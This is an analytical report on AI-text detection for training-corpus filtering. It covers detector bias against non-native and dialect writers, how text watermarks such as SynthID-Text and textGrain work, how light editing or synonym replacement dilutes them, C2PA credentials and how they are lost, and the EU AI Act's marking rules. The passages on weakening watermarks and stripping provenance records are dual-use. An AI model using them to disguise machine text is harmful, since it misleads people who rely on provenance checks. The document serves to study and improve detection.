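In Czech, the non-native essays were less predictable than the native ones, the reverse of the English result. Al Ali and colleagues attribute this to learners' grammar and spelling mistakes, which make their text less predictable, while a limited vocabulary makes it more predictable. Czech words have many different endings, so learners have more opportunities to make mistakes, and the effect of the mistakes outweighs that of the limited vocabulary. Learners' writing becomes more predictable as they improve.

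Plagramme showed no consistent difference between native and non-native writers of Czech, though the advanced groups had only 29 essays each, so the 3.5% false positive rate there is a single essay. On the English essays, it flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23%) and none of the US ones. Al Ali and colleagues call this notable progress, since the best detector in 2023 had flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays, but the gap between TOEFL and US writers is still large. The true gap may be larger, because Liang and colleagues published the essays and the makers of a newer detector like Plagramme could have trained on them.

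Plagramme's scores on the English essays had almost no correlation with perplexity, so perplexity doesn't explain why it flagged the TOEFL essays. A detector can therefore flag one group more often without relying on perplexity. Nobody has shown what caused Plagramme to flag these essays.

In one of their own classifiers, a formatting difference looked like bias. The classifier labeled 71.6% of the native schoolchildren's essays as human but only 52.4% of the non-native essays. The schoolchildren's files contained non-breaking spaces, which none of the other datasets had. When the researchers replaced these with ordinary spaces, the figure for native essays dropped to 42.4%, below the figure for non-native essays.

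Two larger studies suggest that a smaller bias remains in English. Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) tested 16 detectors on student essays in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*. According to Pindrop, the company behind the study, most of the detectors flagged English learners' essays more often than native speakers', but the effect was usually small and varied by detector.

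In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), who work at Grammarly's maker, Superhuman, ran four free detectors on about 4,000 essays by English learners and 4,000 by other students. Recall, the share of a class that a detector correctly identifies, was 2 to 8 percentage points lower for learners with all four detectors. They say they scored only human texts, so recall should be the share recognized as human. But they also describe their results as measuring how well the detectors find AI text, so the numbers are hard to interpret.

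These results suggest that the problem in English is much smaller than it was in 2023 and varies between detectors. None of the tests used ordinary web pages by non-native writers, which a filter would have to classify.

### The same document before and after editing

When a study compares two groups of writers, other differences between the groups could always explain the result. *Style as a Confound*, Park and colleagues' study of professionally edited documents, avoids this by comparing each document with its own edited version, so the writer, topic and content stay the same and only the language changes. If non-native phrasing causes false flags, having a native speaker edit it should reduce them.

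The editors followed a 25-page guide to correcting grammar, clarity, naturalness and word choice without changing the meaning. Academic papers made up 52.9% of the documents and admissions writing 37.6%. Park and colleagues used 13 detectors: four that rely on simple token statistics, six more elaborate zero-shot detectors and three trained classifiers.

As the earlier results for Fast-DetectGPT and MAGE suggest, the same edits moved different detectors in opposite directions. The effect size in this table is Cohen's d, which expresses the average change in score in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The last two columns show the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the fifth of documents with the least editing and the fifth with the most:

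| Detector | Effect size | Least edited | Most edited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy | +0.44 | −0.009 | +0.032 |
| GLTR | +0.34 | +0.006 | +0.019 |
| LastDE+ | +0.28 | +0.027 | +0.037 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | +0.21 | +0.025 | +0.055 |
| RoBERTa | +0.09 | +0.012 | +0.028 |
| RADAR | −0.27 | −0.014 | −0.058 |
| MAGE | −0.36 | −0.032 | −0.214 |
| BiScope | −0.49 | +0.009 | −0.040 |

A positive number means the edited version looked more like AI text. Heavier editing generally strengthened the effect each detector already showed. Across the full dataset, the effect was large enough to matter in practice for only seven of the 13 detectors.

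Editing by native speakers mostly raised AI scores from detectors that measure predictability. The type of editing may explain why Liang and colleagues' result looks like the opposite. They told ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary, whereas the professional editors mainly made the text correct and natural. In a sample of 6,000 documents, the ratio of distinct words to total words barely moved, from 0.407 to 0.412. Where that ratio did rise, AI scores tended to fall slightly. So richer vocabulary may lower a text's score while corrections raise it, which agrees with Al Ali and colleagues' account of Czech.

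The study can't show that detectors are biased against non-native writers, because it includes no native writers for comparison. It also includes no AI-generated text, so a detector with a low false positive rate here may rarely flag anything at all.

The near-zero rate for Binoculars needs particular caution because the paper's rescaling formula turns a high ratio of actual to expected surprise into a high AI score, whereas Binoculars treats a low ratio as a sign of machine text. If Park and colleagues used the usual ratio, their documents averaged about 0.905. That is barely above Binoculars' standard threshold of 0.901, below which it flags text, so it would probably have flagged a large share of these documents.

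### Plain writing and corrected writing

A non-native writer's text can look machine-made because they write plainly or because they had AI correct it. A detector's score doesn't distinguish these cases, but they call for different responses.

Flagging plain writing that no AI has touched is a mistake by any standard. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) suggests that text that looks AI-written may be hard to distinguish from text that is merely typical, since a score based only on predictability can detect machine text. A developer can reduce these errors by choosing a better detector or a different threshold. Watermark tests avoid this problem in principle because, as Ghosal and colleagues note, their false positive rate doesn't depend on how a person writes.

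A detector can flag a non-native writer's page because it mistakes unaided writing for AI text, or because the writer used AI to correct the page. Flagging a corrected page is a mistake only if the developer wants to keep lightly edited text, which the developer has to decide however accurate the detector is. A developer can measure how often unaided writing is flagged by testing the detector on learners' writing from before 2022, when hardly anyone could have used a chatbot to correct it. Recent pages include both unaided and corrected writing, so their flag rate combines the two problems.

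They can also combine. By the earlier reasoning about corrected typos, people who write plainly and make mistakes run the highest risk when they let a model fix their grammar, and Al Ali and colleagues describe learners as writing this way. But none of these studies compared native and non-native writers after the same AI correction.

The bias tests also don't show how much more often non-native writers use AI editing, because most of the texts tested predate ChatGPT. Park and colleagues' later documents offer a weak hint. Professional editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's flag rate by 5.4 percentage points in 2018–2022 but by only 1.6 points in 2023–2025, and the effect on MAGE shrank from 13.0 points to 3.1. Perhaps more authors had already run their drafts through AI, which left less for the editors to fix, but the study has no record of whether they did.

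### What unequal errors do to a corpus

Suppose that a developer has a million human-written English documents and that non-native writers wrote 10% of them. The detector flags 2% of native documents and 20% of non-native ones, and the developer removes everything it flags. That leaves 882,000 native and 80,000 non-native documents, so the non-native share is

80,000 / (80,000 + 882,000) = 8.3%

The filter wrongly removed 38,000 documents. Non-native writers wrote 20,000 of these, although they wrote only a tenth of the corpus. The developer can't see this disparity from the overall false positive rate, which is only 3.8%.

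In general, if non-native writers have a share s of the corpus, and the detector flags a fraction a of their documents and a fraction b of everyone else's, the share after filtering is

s(1 − a) / [s(1 − a) + (1 − s)(1 − b)]

Applying this to the rates measured on essays gives a rough idea of the range, though web pages could produce quite different rates:

| Source of the rates | Native flagged | Non-native flagged | Non-native share, starting from 10% |
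| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented example | 2% | 20% | 8.3% |
| Liang and colleagues, seven detectors, 2023 | 5.19% | 61.22% | 4.3% |
| Al Ali and colleagues, Plagramme, same English essays | 0% | 23.1% | 7.9% |
| Al Ali and colleagues, Plagramme, Czech essays | 1% | 2% | 9.9% |

With the 2023 detectors, more than half of the non-native share would have disappeared. With the Czech rates, the change is negligible.

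Losses on some subjects can be larger than the average over the whole corpus. For example, non-native writers may have written most of the English pages about a small town in Vietnam. If they wrote 80% of those pages, the filter in the invented example would remove 16.4% of the human pages on that subject, compared with 3.8% overall. These pages may also be the hardest for a developer to replace.

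Even a detector with equal false positive rates can reduce the non-native share if the groups use AI editing at different rates. Say that the detector flags 2% of untouched documents and 30% of lightly edited ones, whoever wrote them. If AI has edited 40% of the non-native documents and 20% of the native ones, the detector flags

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 30% = 13.2% of non-native documents

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6% of native documents

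and the non-native share falls from 10% to about 9.5%. These numbers are invented too, but they show that a detector could pass a bias test on old essays and still remove more of one group's recent writing.

### Dialects and quality filters

Similar problems may affect native speakers whose English differs from the standard. Basu and colleagues' benchmark includes short texts in African American Vernacular English and in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. These are the recall figures for three of their detectors:

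| Texts | Desklib | E5-small | RADAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard American English | 35% | 97% | 72% |
| African American Vernacular English | 20% | 71% | 52% |
| Singlish | 26% | 35% | 25% |

If recall means the share of human texts recognized as human, which is uncertain, E5-small flagged 29% of the African American Vernacular English texts and 65% of the Singlish ones, but only 3% of those in Standard American English. The texts came from different collections, so dialect may not be the only difference between them. The fourth detector, ZipPy, had a recall of 98% or 99% on all three.

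Low perplexity probably does not explain these gaps, because nonstandard spelling and grammar should be less predictable to a model trained mostly on standard English. A trained classifier's scores on unfamiliar text could instead depend on its training examples.

The quality filter that runs earlier in the pipeline may also remove pages by some of the same writers. If trained on carefully edited prose, it could give low scores to pages with learners' mistakes or dialect grammar. A learner who has AI fix the mistakes may get past the quality filter but risks losing the page to the AI screen.

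Losses from separate filters add up. If a quality filter and an AI screen each independently removed 2% of native pages and 20% of non-native pages, the non-native share would fall from 10% to 6.9%. The loss would be smaller if both filters tended to remove the same pages. A developer who tests only the AI screen would miss the loss from the earlier quality filter.

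## Watermarks in text that a model has only edited

Document-level detectors infer a text's origin from its style, whereas a watermark test checks whether the words follow a pattern set by a secret key. The model's provider uses the key to decide some word choices as the model writes, and anyone with the key can later test a text for the pattern. The pattern adds no characters, and readers can't see it.

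A watermark therefore needs words that the model chose, and a model that only corrects a person's text chooses few of them.

### Green lists

Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed one of the first watermarks for language models. At each position, the software takes three steps:

1. It combines the preceding token with the secret key and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list. The same token and key always give the same split.
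2. It multiplies the weight of every green token by a fixed factor.
3. It picks the next token according to the new weights.

Suppose "roll" and "come" are equally likely as the next word, and "roll" is green while "come" is red. If the software triples the weight of green tokens, "roll" outweighs "come" 3 to 1, so the model writes "roll" 75% of the time. After a different word, "roll" might be red, so the watermark doesn't favor the same words everywhere.

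The detector doesn't need the language model. It uses the key to rebuild the lists and counts the green tokens. If each list holds half the vocabulary, about half the tokens in a person's text are green by chance, since the writer didn't know the lists. For G green tokens out of T, the score is

z = (G − 0.5T) / (0.5√T)

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. With 150 green tokens out of 200, z is 50 / 7.07, or about 7.1. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging texts with a z above 4, which happens by chance in about 3 of every 100,000 unmarked texts. In a stricter version that forbids red tokens altogether, 16 tokens are enough to reach that score.

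### SynthID-Text

Green lists change the model's probabilities, which can make its text worse. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, avoids this. Averaged over all possible keys, each token keeps the probability that the model gave it. The method picks each token through a small tournament:

1. The software combines the last few tokens with the key to give every token in the vocabulary a row of random-looking bits, each 0 or 1.
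2. It draws a set of candidates using the model's ordinary probabilities. The same token can come up more than once.
3. It pairs the candidates, and in each pair the one with the higher first bit wins. Ties are random.
4. The winners meet in a second round, which uses the second bit, and so on until one candidate is left.

For example, suppose the software draws "roll", "come", "roll" and "move", with these invented bits:

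| Token | First bit | Second bit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| roll | 0 | 1 |
| come | 1 | 1 |
| move | 1 | 0 |

In the first round, "come" beats one "roll" and "move" beats the other. In the second, "come" beats "move", so the model writes "come". Real tournaments have more rounds, and Google's open-source version works directly on the model's probabilities instead of drawing candidates one by one.

The detector recomputes the bits of every token in a text and averages them. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text, because watermarked sampling favors tokens with more 1s.

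### Why copied words carry almost no mark

If two different tokens meet in the first round, the winner's first bit is 1 unless both have a 0, so it is 1 with a probability of 75%. If two copies of the same token meet, the winner's bit is 1 only half the time, as in unmarked text. The average first bit is therefore

1/2 + (1 − Σp²) / 4

where Σp² adds up the squared probabilities of all the tokens and is the chance that two candidates are the same. The table shows how quickly the mark fades when the model is sure of the next word. It assumes two possible words, and for the green list it assumes that exactly one of them is green and that green tokens get triple weight.

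| Probabilities of the two words | Green tokens, green-list scheme | Average first bit, SynthID-Text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% and 50% | 75.0% | 0.625 |
| 90% and 10% | 60.7% | 0.545 |
| 99% and 1% | 51.3% | 0.505 |

*TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, proves that any watermark that preserves the model's probabilities can gain no more evidence from a token than the randomness, or entropy, that the key removes from it.

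A model that corrects a person's draft has the draft in its prompt. After it writes "We were late for the", the next word is almost certain to be "ferry", as in the draft, so the watermark key has almost no effect on the choice. Many corrections leave no choice either. In the ferry sentence from the first section, "was" could only become "were", and "seen" could only become "saw". The polished version does contain real choices, such as "watched" and "roll".

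Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the same explanation with a factual example. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only correct next word is "Mathematica", so a watermark can't influence the choice.

### How far light editing dilutes the mark

The effect on a whole page is easy to work out for the green-list scheme. Suppose that the model freely chose a share f of the page's T tokens, and that 75% of those are green. The other tokens are the person's and are green half the time. The expected number of green tokens is then

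0.75fT + 0.5(1 − f)T = 0.5T + 0.25fT

which exceeds chance by 0.25fT. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.5√T, gives

expected z = 0.5 · f · √T

To reach an expected z of 4, a text needs 64 / f² tokens:

| Share of tokens the model chose | Expected z for 1,000 tokens | Tokens needed for z = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 15.8 | 64 |
| 50% | 7.9 | 256 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 1,600 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 6,400 |
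| 5% | 0.8 | 25,600 |

A text of 25,600 tokens is about 19,000 words long, far longer than most web pages. Halving the model's share quadruples the length needed.

A lower threshold helps only a little. If the developer accepts a false positive rate of 1%, the z threshold falls to 2.33, but a 1,000-token page where the model chose 5% of the tokens would still go undetected about 94% of the time.

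Other watermarks give similar results. Meta's earlier watermark, TextSeal, builds on Gumbel-max, a method Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022 while working at OpenAI. Gumbel-max uses the key to give every possible token a random-looking number R between 0 and 1, then picks the token with the highest R^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. The detector adds up −ln(1 − R) over the tokens, which averages 1 per token in unmarked text. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that marking raises the expected total by at least 0.645 times the text's entropy. Suppose the model had a real choice at 50 of 1,000 positions, each with an entropy of 1 (in natural-log units). The expected total would rise by at least 32, but chance alone moves the total by about 32 in either direction, so the mark would be hard to distinguish from noise.

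Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, studied the problem for textGrain, OpenAI's watermark. They consider texts of n tokens in which a share ε still carries the mark. They write Δ for the probability that the model gave to everything except its top choice, so Δ is close to 0 for a nearly certain word. As texts get longer, detection is possible under these conditions:

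| Watermark | The quantity that must shrink more slowly than 1/√n |
| --- | --- |
| Gumbel-max | ε · √Δ |
| textGrain, basic version | ε · Δ |

If Δ stays constant, both conditions reduce to the square-root rule in the dilution formula. But textGrain loses much more when the model is nearly certain of each word. For a Δ of 0.01, √Δ is 0.1, which is ten times larger. textGrain is therefore a particularly poor fit for proofread text, where the model is nearly certain of most words. The result describes a trend as texts grow and doesn't set a minimum length for any particular page.

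Some editing tools may leave no watermark. If a model lists suggested changes and the writer types them into her own draft, each change follows different words there than it did in the model's output, so the detector would compute the wrong lists or bits for the changed words.

### Which models mark their text

European Union law has required providers to mark AI-generated content since August 2, 2026, and the main providers have responded differently.

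Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini. Anthropic announced on August 14 that Claude would use a version of the same method, and it applies the mark worldwide, including when customers reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services. The current list in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* covers these models:

| Family | Versions with a text watermark |
| --- | --- |
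| Fable | 5, 5.1, 5.2 |
| Mythos | 5, 5.1, 5.2 |
| Opus | 3, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5, 5.5 |
| Sonnet | 4.5, 4.6, 5, 5.5 |
| Haiku | 4.5, 5.5 |

Six of the older models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) may not mark text reliably if a customer changes how randomly the model picks words. Many of the listed models also came out before Anthropic added the watermark, so their earlier output is unmarked.

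OpenAI announced its textGrain watermark on October 5, 2026. In an update to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI said it was extending its provenance work to text in the EU. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, OpenAI planned to mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex for users in the EU over the following weeks. Businesses anywhere that use its models through the API can turn the watermark on for some models, but it is off by default. Most ChatGPT text from outside the EU therefore remains unmarked.

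Like SynthID-Text, textGrain preserves the model's probabilities when they are averaged over all possible keys. Its first author, Xiang Li, explained how in an interview for *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), a *China Science Daily* article. Suppose a model is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold". Half of the keys might raise the probability of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average stays at 50%. With any one key, the choice is still partly random, so the model can answer the same question differently each time. OpenAI sets how much of this randomness the key may remove.

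### What textGrain's test results mean

The available figures come from OpenAI's own tests, at a false positive rate of 1%. In answers to psychology questions, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. OpenAI reported "substantially lower" detection rates for mathematics, where the model has less freedom in its wording.

Desmarais, in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.'s New Rules*, reports what happened when testers replaced words in 400-token passages with synonyms:

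| Words replaced | Passages detected |
| --- | --- |
| None | 92% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 25% | 17% |

The starting point for the drop to 17% is therefore 92%, although some news reports compare it with the 95% from the psychology test.

Replacing a quarter of the words removed far more than a quarter of the signal. If the detector's scores follow a bell curve, a 92% detection rate means the average score was 3.7 standard deviations above chance. At 66% it was 2.7, and at 17% it was 1.4. The 10% replacement thus left about 73% of the signal, and the 25% replacement left about 37%. Li told Desmarais that changing one word can disturb the mark at several positions, because each choice depends on the tokens before it. The numbers are consistent with this. If a position kept its mark only when it and the two words before it were unchanged, the 10% replacement would leave 0.9³ = 73% of the signal and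 the 25% replacement would leave 0.75³ = 42%.

These tests use model text that people changed, whereas a lightly edited page is a person's text with a few changes by a model. OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate for that case. A detection rate of 95% at 400 tokens implies an average score of about 4, or 0.2√T for T tokens. If the model chose 5% of the tokens on a 1,000-token page, the average score would be about 0.3. The detector would flag about 2% of such pages, compared with 1% of pages that AI never touched.

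Detection also appears to be weaker in other languages. Lupa.cz's *Nevymahatelné nařízení EU*, a Czech news article, puts textGrain's detection rate at 42% to 69% for unedited text in European languages other than English. It doesn't list the languages or the length of the passages, so this range is less certain than the English figures. Li said in the Chinese interview that settings tuned on English can't be used unchanged for Chinese, because the two languages differ in vocabulary and in how predictable their words are. Poorly fitting settings could also explain some of the drop in European languages. With lower detection rates, a watermark filter would remove a smaller share of the AI-generated text in Czech or Portuguese, say, than in English.

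The *TextSeal2* paper compares several watermarks under the same conditions. Sander and colleagues had a model with nine billion parameters answer everyday questions in 200 tokens and set each detector to a false positive rate of 0.1%. They repeated the test with speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up generation in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them:

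| Watermark | Detected, ordinary generation | Detected, speculative decoding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

Rates fall because the large model replaces some of the drafted tokens, and the replacements may have no mark or carry one from a different key. OpenAI's own procedure for speculative decoding raised textGrain's rate to 84% but made generation slightly less efficient. Meta developed the method that did best, and the results cover only one model, so other companies' products may perform differently. But even in text that a model wrote entirely, providers can lose many marks for reasons unrelated to editing.

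### Proofread text and Claude

Anthropic has made two statements about proofreading that seem to conflict. Its August announcement says that if Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, the changes "might be too few to register". Its support page says that text written by someone else can carry a Claude mark if, for example, Claude proofread it.

Both statements can be true, because "proofreading" can mean anything from making a few corrections, which leaves no detectable watermark, to rewording every other sentence, which can leave a clear one. For a 2,000-token essay, the green-list formula gives an expected z of 1.1 if the model chose 5% of the tokens and 6.7 if it chose 30%. Claude uses a different watermark, so the exact numbers would differ, but the tokens it didn't choose would dilute the signal in a similar way.

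GPT-4o changed about 15% of the text even when Saha and Feizi asked for an "extremely minor" polish. If each of those changes was a free choice, a 1,000-token page would have an expected z of about 2.4, near the threshold for a 1% false positive rate, and a detector would flag about half of such pages. But many changes are forced corrections, so the share flagged would probably be lower.

A mark also can't show who wrote the first draft. Anthropic notes that its detector can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. OpenAI makes a similar point about textGrain, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU*. A mark suggests that an OpenAI model was involved in producing the passage, but it doesn't measure how much work a human put into it.

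A weak watermark is as ambiguous as a mid-range EditLens score, because a model may have edited a person's text, or a person may have reworded AI-generated text until most of the watermark was gone.

The mark is weak in lightly edited pages, so a watermark filter would pass nearly all of them, whereas GLTR flagged about four in ten after GPT-4o's lightest polish. This suits a developer who wants to keep such pages, but the filter would be almost no help in finding them for a developer who wants to remove every page that AI has touched.

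### Finding marked passages in mixed documents

Dilution is easier to overcome in segmented mixed text, where a person pastes a model's paragraphs into her own document. Suppose a 2,000-token page contains a watermarked passage of 200 tokens. The green-list formula gives an expected z of 2.2 for the whole page, but 7.1 for the passage alone. A detector that found the right 200 tokens could easily identify the watermark.

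TextSeal searches for such passages by scoring many stretches of the document and extracting the non-overlapping ones with the strongest evidence. With so many stretches tested, some will score highly by chance, so a search like this needs a stricter threshold for each one. Sander and colleagues report that the search still found marked text with confidence when the document was ten times as long as the marked text. Tests that scored the whole document at once failed at that ratio.

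The search doesn't help with light editing, which produces blended text. If the model's choices are spread evenly through a page and make up 5% of its tokens, they also make up about 5% of every paragraph. A paragraph is shorter than the page, so its expected z is even lower. The search would help only if the edits were concentrated, for example if the model had rewritten only the introduction.

TextSeal's detector can also give more weight to words where the model probably had several likely options. A second language model estimates the entropy at each position. This works well for generated text but should help much less with corrected text, because the second model has only the published page as input. It may estimate high entropy after "We were late for the", even though the editing model had the person's draft, which contained "ferry", and gave that word a probability close to 1. The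 detector would then give more weight to the person's own words, which carry no watermark.

### Using watermarks to screen a corpus

Watermark tests have two advantages for a corpus builder. They take little compute, because the basic versions need only the key and some simple arithmetic, not a language model with billions of parameters. Their false positive rate is also predictable, because the scores of unmarked text follow a known distribution. A developer can therefore calculate the threshold instead of estimating it from a sample of human texts, which might not resemble the crawl.

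If none of the 1.59 billion usable pages in an average Common Crawl scan were watermarked, a test with a 1% false positive rate would still flag about 16 million of them. With a threshold of z = 4, it would flag about 50,000. The calculation assumes that each token is independent evidence, which isn't true of repeated phrases. If a menu or legal notice appears ten times on a page, one chance match in it counts ten times. Detectors avoid this by scoring each combination of a token and its preceding words only once.

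Most corpus builders can't run the tests. Each provider has its own key, so a developer would need access to a separate detector for each one. Anthropic's detector is in private preview, open to regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and similar groups, and to some companies that need to check their own Claude output. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organizations case by case, and cites the risk of errors as one reason for restricting access. Google's open-source release of SynthID-Text lets other developers watermark their own models' output, but they can't use it to detect Gemini's text without Gemini's key.

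A provider can use its own watermark key to keep its models' output out of its training data, a use that *TextSeal* (Sander et al.) mentions. Google, for example, could look for Gemini text in a crawl with its key, but not for Claude text.

Publishing a key would let anyone test for the watermark. TextSeal2 supports this by combining two keys in the same watermark: a public key for a weaker test and a private key that the provider would keep for a stronger one. The weaker test would miss even more light editing, but outside developers could use it to remove strongly marked pages from a whole crawl.

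Watermark coverage is also poor, especially for openly available models, because users run them on their own computers and can switch off a watermark that is applied during word selection. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, avoid this by building the watermark into the model's final layer, which turns its internal numbers into word probabilities. They released watermarked versions of four popular open models and report that the watermark is harder to remove by further training than earlier ones of this kind. But people can keep using unwatermarked models, including those they have already downloaded.

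Older text is a larger gap. Visokay and colleagues estimated that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Anthropic announced its watermark that month, and OpenAI announced textGrain two months later, so almost all the ChatGPT and Claude text on those pages is unmarked, and no later change to the models can mark it.

As a result, the absence of a mark is weak evidence that a page was written without AI. Suppose AI helped write 30% of the pages in a new collection, and a developer can detect a mark on one in five of those. Removing the marked pages would lower the AI-assisted share only to about 26%. A developer could still use the marked pages to test a document-level detector, since a strong mark is much better evidence of a model's involvement than another detector's result. But the sample would be biased, because it would contain few lightly edited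 texts.

### Translation and fairness

Plain English with common phrases is no more likely than a novelist's prose to match a watermark's secret key by chance, so a watermark test avoids the false positives that Liang and colleagues found with the TOEFL essays.

People who rely on AI to write in a second language will publish marked text more often than others. In a 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*, OpenAI warned that watermarking could stigmatize AI as a writing tool for non-native English speakers.

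Translation is the clearest case because Claude chooses every word, and Anthropic confirms that Claude's translations carry the watermark. Suppose a Vietnamese historian writes an article and has Claude translate it into English, while an American colleague writes one in English and has Claude fix his commas. If each article is 600 tokens long and the green-list formula applies, the expected z is about 12 for the historian's article and close to 0 for her colleague's. A filter would remove her article and keep his, although both did their own research and wrote their own first drafts.

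A model produced the English wording of her article, so a developer who wants human phrasing has a reason to leave it out, but a developer who wants human knowledge would lose the kind of page that is scarce in English. A translated article and one that Claude invented can carry equally strong watermarks, so the test can't be used to exempt translations.

Under OpenAI's plan, ChatGPT watermarks a translation by default for a user in France, but not for a user in Vietnam or the United States. A corpus filter that relied on textGrain would therefore remove more AI-assisted pages by people in Europe than by people elsewhere who used ChatGPT in the same way.

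## Metadata, dates and edit histories as evidence of origin

Provenance metadata is information about a document's origin that is attached to the document but isn't part of its wording. It can record three corrected commas as easily as a whole generated essay, whereas a watermark is part of the wording and fades when a model chooses few of the words. But metadata helps a corpus builder only if it is still attached when the page reaches the corpus.

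### How a Content Credential works

The best-known format for such records is the Content Credential, a standard from an industry group called C2PA (the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity). Suppose a woman writes an article in a word processor that supports it. Following the specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the program does four things when she saves the file:

1. It writes statements about the file, called assertions. One might give the date, and another contains a hash, which is a short code computed from the file's contents.
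2. It bundles the assertions into a claim.
3. It signs the claim with a private key, which produces the claim signature.
4. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest and attaches this to the file.

To check the credential, a program recomputes the file's hash, which won't match the stored one if even a comma has changed. It then checks the signature against the signer's public certificate. If both checks succeed, the file hasn't changed since the holder of the matching private key signed it.

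Neither test shows that the assertions are true. If the woman had retyped a chatbot's essay into her word processor, the manifest would list a new file by her, and both tests would succeed.

The standard treats creating and editing as different actions. A new text gets the action "created". If a program opens an existing text and changes it, the manifest lists "opened" and then "edited", and refers to the earlier version as an "ingredient". If the earlier version had its own manifest, the new file can include it, so a checker can trace the text's earlier versions. Another field gives the type of source, with separate values for a model's output and for a mixture that includes such output.

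A person's signed draft followed by a signed AI edit would be very good evidence for a corpus builder, but every program in the chain has to support signing. If a writer pastes an unsigned draft into a chatbot, the signed history can only start with the chatbot. The action "edited" covers anything from one changed comma to a new structure, so even a complete chain shows how much the model changed only if the earlier draft is available for comparison.

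### Credentials for text

Manifests usually sit inside image and video files. Version 2.4 of the specification also has three methods for text, according to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a software library that supports all three:

| Kind of text | Where the manifest goes |
| --- | --- |
| Web page (HTML) | In the page's code, or in a separate file that the code links to |
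| Structured text, such as program code or Markdown | In a comment or header, between lines that mark its beginning and end |
| Plain text | In a run of invisible characters |

The invisible characters are called variation selectors. They normally set which version of the preceding character is displayed, such as a black-and-white or a color version of a symbol. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has 256 of them. A byte also has 256 possible values, so a program can encode any manifest by using one selector for each byte. A manifest of 5,000 bytes would add 5,000 invisible characters, about as many as the visible ones in an 800-word article.

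A document from the Unicode Consortium objects that this use of variation selectors breaks Unicode's rules for them. The C2PA specification recommends the method only where no other is feasible, according to Docs.rs' *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation of another software library. For formats that can't hold manifests, C2PA also allows publishers to keep them in a separate repository, but then a crawler has to know where to look.

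### One signed page on its way to a corpus

Suppose a retired ferry captain writes a short memoir and has an AI writing tool fix the grammar. The tool exports the memoir with a signed record of the edit. This table shows what would probably happen to that record, judging from how the methods work:

| Step | Manifest in the HTML code | Manifest in invisible characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The captain pastes the memoir into his blog | Left behind, unless the blog software signs the new page | Can travel with the text |
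| A reader pastes two paragraphs into a forum | Left behind | Left behind, or present with a hash that no longer matches |
| A crawler saves the page | Saved, but a linked manifest needs a separate download | Saved |
| An extraction program keeps only the main text | Removed with the rest of the code | Removed if the program deletes unusual characters |

If the extraction program keeps the invisible characters, thousands of them end up in the training text, and the hash check may still fail because the program has changed the spacing. Deduplication can also discard the record by keeping an unsigned copy of the memoir and dropping the signed one.

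A developer therefore has to read manifests before extracting the text and run detectors afterward. The developer can then store the result of the manifest check with the text in the corpus. Most pages will still have no manifest, because any step between the writing tool and the crawler can remove it, and people can also delete it on purpose. A missing manifest is therefore almost no evidence that a person wrote the page without AI, although a valid record of AI editing is strong evidence that a model edited it.

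### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to ensure that its output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The requirement covers text, images, audio and video. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the legal text.

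The same paragraph contains an exception for editing. As quoted by Search Engine Journal, the duty doesn't apply "to the extent" that a system only helps with standard editing, or makes no substantial change to the material it was given or to its meaning. The words "to the extent" tie the exception to what a system does in a particular case, so the marking duty can cover an essay that a chatbot writes but not one whose commas it fixes.

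The European Commission (2026) interprets these terms in its Guidelines on Article 50. Text doesn't have to come entirely from a model to need a mark. A mixture of human and AI material counts too, if the AI's part goes beyond standard editing. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final Guidelines, describes where they put the limit:

| What the model did to a text | Does the output need a mark? |
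| --- | --- |
| Corrected spelling or grammar | No |
| Made minor changes to the style | No |
| Translated it | No |
| Summarized it | Yes |
| Substantially rewrote it | Yes |

The exemption for translation is new in the final version. The Guidelines aren't binding, but national authorities will use them as their main reference.

In the ferry example from the first section, the exception would cover the grammar correction and probably the polish, but not the rewrite, so the legal limit is close to the one between light editing and rewriting. A developer who wants to remove only generated text therefore loses little through the exception. The law is of little help in removing every page that AI has touched, because a lightly edited page could have no mark even if every provider obeyed the law perfectly.

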